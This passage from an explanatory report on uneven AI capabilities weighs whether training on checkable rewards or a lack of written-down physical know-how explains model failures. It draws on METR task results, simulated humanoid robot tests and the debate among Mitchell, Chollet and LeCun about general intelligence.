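Other results fit the account less well. If training on checkable rewards makes the order of difficulty for models less like the order for humans, the time a task takes people should predict success less well for recent models than for older ones. But Nguyen and Fithian found that, for AI systems released up to May 2026, a curve with the same slope for every system generally predicted new results better than a separate slope for each. This isn't strong evidence against the account, which mainly predicts a gap between work that a program can check and work that it can't, because a program can check all of METR's tasks.

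In the office study, models did no better in computing and mathematics than in other jobs. Workers accepted 56% of the computing and mathematics answers, compared with 64% in office and administrative support. The computing tasks were longer, which explains part of the difference, and workers judged written answers without running code. The study also included many small and older models. Even so, the result suggests that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't automatically make a model good at everything a programmer does.

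### Robots and skills that nobody writes down

Robot control is a clearer test because many household jobs are easy for people and a program can easily check whether they were done. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), leading models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, a head camera and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then tried the task in ten new scenes.

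The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

For most people, the order would be reversed. Many adults can't read a melody or find a checkmate, but nearly all can put a plate in a rack. Because the same robot was used for every task, this comparison is more convincing than one between mathematics and housework. However, no people operated the robot. A person who had to move it by writing code might also drop the plate but manage the piano, since that only requires pressing the right keys.

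The checkable-rewards account doesn't easily explain why models struggle with the dishwasher task, because the simulator can check whether the dish is in the rack. The account would also need the assumption that developers have done little of this kind of training in simulated kitchens. The rival account is that models lack physical skill because people seldom write it down. Cookbooks and manuals include the instruction to load the dishwasher, but not how far to open the fingers or when to let go of a plate.

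Good evidence supports this account. In Anthropic's robot experiments, models mostly failed when they had to control the robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports a similar divide on RoboColiseum, a simulated robot test. Four leading language models beat specialised robot software at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed the best specialised system on handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once a prompt told it to hold the handles, it could make the right movement and lifted the pot with both hands.

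Robots that learn from demonstrations provide similar evidence. *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an interview in Scientific American, describes how people remotely guide a robot through a task hundreds of times and then train a model on the recordings. The test's designer had expected tasks such as inserting a key to require a sense of touch, but robots learned them from video with enough demonstrations.

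Yet a model can sometimes do well at a task that little text describes. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that had made a large advance in 3D modelling, used a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. After five tries, the painting was surprisingly good. Some spatial skill evidently carries over from work on a computer to control of a robot arm, and the computer work may well have included tasks a program could check.

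The two accounts differ most clearly on tasks that have one of the two advantages but not the other:

| Task | Have people written a lot about how to do it? | Can a program check success? | Recent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Yes | Yes | Major open problems solved |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | Yes | No | Below people |
| Loading the simulated dishwasher | No | Yes | 5 dishes in 90 attempts |

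Each account explains one failure well and the other poorly, so both are probably partly right. A direct test would be to train a model in thousands of simulated kitchens, with checkable rewards and no human demonstrations. If it soon learned to load a dishwasher, the main obstacle would have been a lack of practice rather than text.

### Are people the right yardstick?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers such unevenness a sign that models lack the general intelligence people have. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she argues that people who are good at one thing are often good at similar things, while a model can excel at one problem and fail at another that looks much the same to us. The essay also quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*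 (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence", which researchers should study with the careful controls that psychologists use for babies and animals.

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By that definition, many impressive skills are weak evidence of intelligence if each one took an enormous amount of training.

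Critics of this view reply that human abilities are uneven too. People easily recognise a friend's face but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, and most of us forget a phone number within a minute. We don't usually call this jagged, because employers long ago had people use calculators for arithmetic and write down what they needed to remember. Jobs, tools and exams fit what people can do, so people look general in those settings. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, although he doubts that training on language alone can approximate human intelligence. Chollet partly agrees, and treats human intelligence as general only across the range of problems that people face.

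Some of the failures in this section support the critics because they involve tools designed for people, such as a dishwasher rack made for human hands or small on-screen buttons made for someone with a mouse. METR's follow-up cites a finding that 75% of failures on one computer-use test came from inaccurate clicks. But models also did poorly on a test where they could read web pages as text, so awkward tools don't explain all the failures.

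The argument about tools also doesn't answer Mitchell's claim that human skills predict one another, so that success on one task is a guide to success on the next. Researchers can measure this in both people and models, and models do show some of it. Nguyen and Fithian predicted much of AI systems' performance on METR's tasks by giving each system a single ability score. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between the sets of tasks that different models could complete. A better model therefore tends to be better at most software tasks, and models tend to fail on the same tasks.

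But a ranking of models doesn't necessarily predict what one model will do next. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model's failure on one question hardly predicted failure on others that tested the same skill, and there are no comparable results for people. Giving the same people and models many versions of each task would show how much of the difference Mitchell describes is real and how much comes from choosing questions that models fail.
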